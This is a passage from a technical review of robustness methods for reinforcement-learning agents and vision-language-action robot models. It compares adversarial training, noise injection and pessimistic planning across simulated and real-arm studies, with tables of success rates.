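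Several differences may explain why Pinto and colleagues saw larger gains. Balancing a pole is easy, so ordinary training may already find a nearly optimal policy. The baselines also differed. On the hopper, for example, undefended SAC withstood attacks on its observations far better than undefended PPO. Adding an adversary to a weak algorithm may therefore produce a gain that a better algorithm would provide without one.

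A test with far more joints gave a similar result. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano. They compared five algorithms on a two-handed version of *Clair de Lune*, with random noise added to the actions. A2P-SAC, a version of SAC that trains against an adversary in the action space, kept a higher return than PPO, but so did plain SAC. SCPO, a method designed for disturbed dynamics, did worse than both.

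Xu and colleagues suggest that A2P-SAC benefits from its adversary and that SAC benefits from its stable learning. Since A2P-SAC also learns the way SAC does, the SAC algorithm may account for most of A2P-SAC's result. The methods ranked in the same order in a separate test with noisy rewards, where an action adversary has no obvious reason to help.

Only PPO was tested across the full range of disturbances. Errors in the actions and in the hands' starting positions harmed its performance most, while changes in gravity and friction generally did less harm. On a three-handed version of *Für Elise*, PPO performed worse as more types of disturbance were combined.

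### When random noise is enough, and when it spoils training

Adding noise during training rarely helped in experiments by Glossop and colleagues, although it takes less computation than training an adversary and can expose the policy to the shift it will meet in testing. They trained PPO and RAP with various amounts of noise and tested each policy with various amounts. The policies trained without noise were almost always the best, even in noisy tests. Training with noise on the observations reduced the return to nearly zero. Training with noise on the pole helped slightly when the test was also very noisy, but never enough to match normal performance.

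Doubling PPO's training to 2 million steps did not remove the problem. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent fails to learn the behaviour of both the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

Gu and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of PPO and SAC agents on the half-cheetah. Returns fell faster when the errors appeared only in testing than when they were also present in training. In a separate experiment with a safety limit on a walking robot, one algorithm received more reward with disturbances than without them.

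These results do not really conflict, because noise of the same size can be harmless in one task and overwhelming in another. A pole falls within a fraction of a second of a bad command, whereas a half-cheetah can stumble and continue. Before using noise, a designer should check that an agent can still learn the task with it. Even then, success against the same kind of noise is evidence of robustness only in the channel disturbed during training, such as actions or observations.

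### From one channel to another

The cart-pole tests show how well adversarial training works on other channels, but they do not isolate the effect of the channel used in training. A cleaner experiment trains otherwise identical policies on different channels and tests each policy on all the channels. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) did this with π₀, a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot arm. π₀ learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so the results are only indirect evidence about action-robust and state-adversarial reinforcement learning.

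One part of the training searches for the small change to the demonstrated action that the model fits worst, then trains the model on the changed action. The other part disturbs the model's inputs and trains it to respond with the same action. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

| Disturbance in the test | Ordinary π₀ | Trained on disturbed actions | Trained on disturbed inputs | Trained on both |
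|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Actions (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Camera images (6 kinds) | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3 kinds) | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3 kinds) | 80.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |

Each kind of training helped most against the kind of disturbance it used. Training on disturbed inputs also raised success under wrong actions by 4 points, mainly because of a 14-point gain against a constant error in the command. Training on disturbed actions did not improve average success with disturbed camera images. It raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 40.8%, but lowered success by 9 points with rotated images and 11 points with shifted images.

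Guo and colleagues conclude that robustness in one modality can benefit others, and cite the result for dead pixels. The averages support the weaker claim that some protection carries over, but the designer cannot predict where, and it may come with losses elsewhere. An existing defence that cleans up camera images gained 4 points under disturbed images and nothing measurable on the other channels.

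Including a shift in training was also not sufficient. Guo and colleagues trained one version of the model on randomly chosen input disturbances, and it averaged 61.8% over all 17 kinds of disturbance, slightly below the ordinary model's 62.6%. Their full method repeatedly chooses the input disturbance that currently raises the training error most, and it averaged 76.6%. Without this selection rule, the average was 69.3%. Training on the hardest disturbances can therefore help more than training on random ones from the same set.

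Training did not include external forces on the arm. The full method raised the success rate under these forces from 37.1% to 40.8%, a much smaller gain than for most disturbances included in training.

The model was also fragile to errors in its actions. Noise equal to 2.5% of the permitted range cut its success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. A single error can take the arm somewhere that no demonstration shows, and the model has not been trained to recover from there. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes errors during training and can learn to recover from them.

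### Reinforcement learning on a pretrained robot model

A different method, also called *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds reinforcement learning. It continues training a vision-language-action model in the simulator, with random noise on the model's observations and actions, and includes two penalties. One, like the smoothness penalty, makes the action probabilities less sensitive to the observation. The other limits how far the average action may change from one update to the next.

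The table compares average success rates, in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT learned only from demonstrations, while RIPT-VLA also used reinforcement learning, but without the penalties. The method in the last column adds a schedule that increases the training noise as the policy improves.

| Disturbance in the test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | New method | New method with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of image error | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
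| Three levels of action noise | 53.5 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Rotated images and action noise together | 69.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 82.1 |

These tests disturb the same channels that were noisy in training, observations and actions, and the margins are small. The combined test used 2,000 runs per method, so chance could explain the half-point difference between RIPT-VLA and the new method without a schedule. Adding the schedule gains another 3.4 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

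In the combined test, reinforcement learning without the penalties scored almost 9 points higher than learning from demonstrations alone, so practice in the simulator may matter more here than the penalties. But practice did not always help, since RIPT-VLA did worse than OpenVLA-OFT under action noise. Zhang and colleagues leave changed dynamics and external forces to future work.

### Two faults in the same channel

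Even within one channel, robustness to one fault may not carry over to another. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent vision-language-action models with 22 disturbances at three strengths, using 93,800 simulated runs. The results show how uneven robustness can be, though the study did not compare training methods.

The model TBD-VLA kept 71% of its normal success rate when its joint position readings were noisy, but only 38% when they were missing. Testing a robot with random sensor noise therefore shows little about how it will perform when a sensor fails completely. Another model, UniVLA, kept about 60% with noisy or dark images but 2% with motion blur. For every model, delayed commands did more harm than lost ones.

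The strength of the shift also matters. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate under the mildest of three levels of motion blur, but 2.2% under the strongest. TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three levels.

Comparisons between channels depend on how strong each disturbance is, and there is no natural way to say how much blur equals a given delay. Guo and colleagues found actions to be the most fragile channel, whereas the models tested by Chen and colleagues kept 61% of their success under disturbed actions and 55% under disturbed images. Neither ranking is likely to hold for a particular robot, so the designer has to measure that robot's faults.

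### Tests on a real arm

Guo and colleagues also tested their method on a physical arm, a Fairino FR5 with two cameras. They used 25 demonstrations per task to train policies for four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. Without disturbances, every method succeeded every time.

They then disturbed the calibration of the motors and the communication with the arm, changed the lighting, added irrelevant objects, and gave spoken instructions in dialect or with unusual word order. They added the same artificial errors to the camera images as in simulation. They ran ten trials per task for each type of disturbance. On average, the robust policy's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best baseline's.

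More demonstrations closed part of the gap. In the task of picking up a bowl, the success rates under disturbance were as follows.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary π₀ | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 95.0% |

The robust policy did better with 25 demonstrations than the ordinary one with 100. Regularisation probably explains some of this, because a large network can easily overfit to 25 examples. Ordinary data also had diminishing returns, as the first 25 extra demonstrations added 22.5 points and the next 50 added 5.

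The physical faults were not exact copies of those in training. A badly calibrated motor does not behave like the small worst-case error that the method computes. But the policy had been trained with both disturbed actions and disturbed inputs, so this mostly tests realistic faults in those same two places. It does not show whether training on only one of the two would have been enough. Guo and colleagues left out external forces because these forces could have damaged the robot, and the hardest cases may remain untested on real machines partly for the same reason.

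### Gains without retraining

Leaving the training unchanged is one way to rule out some explanations. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) starts from an agent that has learned a policy and a model of its environment under normal conditions, and adds the adversary only when the agent is in use.

Before each action, the program uses the learned model to simulate several possible futures. At each simulated step, a gradient search shifts the predicted next state, within a fixed distance, towards the state with the lowest estimated value. The program then adjusts the action to do well in these pessimistic futures. Because the model is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, the program stops simulating when predictions from several copies of the model diverge. Without this precaution, the method did worse than the original policy in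 a test on Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

Herremans and colleagues changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio. They trained five agents for each robot and compared each agent with its own unmodified policy. The pessimistic planner lost less return than the unmodified policy in every test, including those that changed two properties at once.

The policy networks stayed the same, so neither extra exploration during training nor regularisation of the networks can explain these gains. A simpler explanation is that any planning helps, so the experiments also included the planner without the adversary. On the hopper, this ordinary planning often brought no improvement, so the pessimism was responsible for the gains there. On Reacher, ordinary planning accounted for a considerable part of the gain.

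Tuning may have contributed. Herremans and colleagues increased the adversary's reach until normal performance collapsed, corrected another setting, and repeated both steps until robustness stopped improving. Anyone who copied this procedure would need at least one changed body for tuning and a different one for the final test.

The protection also takes time at every step. On a fast graphics card, each hopper decision took 0.09 seconds, which allows only about 11 decisions a second. That was with a planning horizon of 20 steps, half the 40 used in the main hopper experiments.

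### New scenes and layouts

Training with small errors in actions or observations does not prepare an agent for a door that has moved. The agent then needs to act differently, but most state-adversarial training rewards it for acting the same way when its observations change slightly.

Gu and colleagues tested ATLA, which trains an agent against a learned observation adversary, on two robot-arm tasks. In one, a door's distance and handle height varied together. In the other, the arm had to lift an object whose position and colour varied together. ATLA's returns were less steady than those of RSC, a method designed to handle such misleading correlations. Because the scenes varied during training as well as testing, the result doesn't show how well ATLA transfers to unseen scenes. The comparison also didn't include an ordinary agent, so it can't show whether ATLA's adversary helped or hurt.

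For pretrained robot models, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position did the most damage. Altered instructions did less harm than most other changes, though they still lowered success by 25.3 points on average. This is probably because the models make little use of the instruction and infer the task from the image. Such a model would appear robust to a misheard command, but would carry out the wrong task whenever the image alone did not show which task was intended.

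Methods that generate training environments train directly for new layouts, and they have the best evidence of handling them. PAIRED was tested on hand-drawn mazes, and robust PLR on copies of racing circuits. These layouts were new but made of familiar parts, such as walls and bends. The evidence on new physics is weaker, because PAIRED's hopper policy was compared only with one trained against an overpowering adversary.

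### The evidence by shift and type of adversary

In the table, "shown" means that training against the adversary worked better under that shift than similar training without it, and "contradicted" means that it had no clear benefit. "Untested" means only that none of these studies made the comparison.

| Shift in the test | Adversary changes actions | Adversary applies its own forces | Adversary changes observations | Adversary builds levels |
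|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Shown on most bodies by Tessler and colleagues; contradicted in piano playing, where plain SAC also did well | Contradicted on cart-pole by Glossop and colleagues | Shown, with a small gain, by Guo and colleagues for a model trained by imitation | Untested |
| False observations | Contradicted on average by Guo and colleagues, despite a gain with dead pixels | Contradicted on cart-pole by Glossop and colleagues | Shown on many simulated bodies and Atari games | Untested |
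| Changed mass or friction | Shown for mass on most bodies, contradicted on the inverted pendulum, by Tessler and colleagues | Shown on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker by Pinto and colleagues | Untested | Shown on the hopper, but only against an agent whose own adversary was too strong |
| New layout or scene | Untested | Untested | Untested against an ordinary agent; less steady than RSC in the tests of Gu and colleagues | Shown in mazes; on race tracks, shown only against an older method of the same type |
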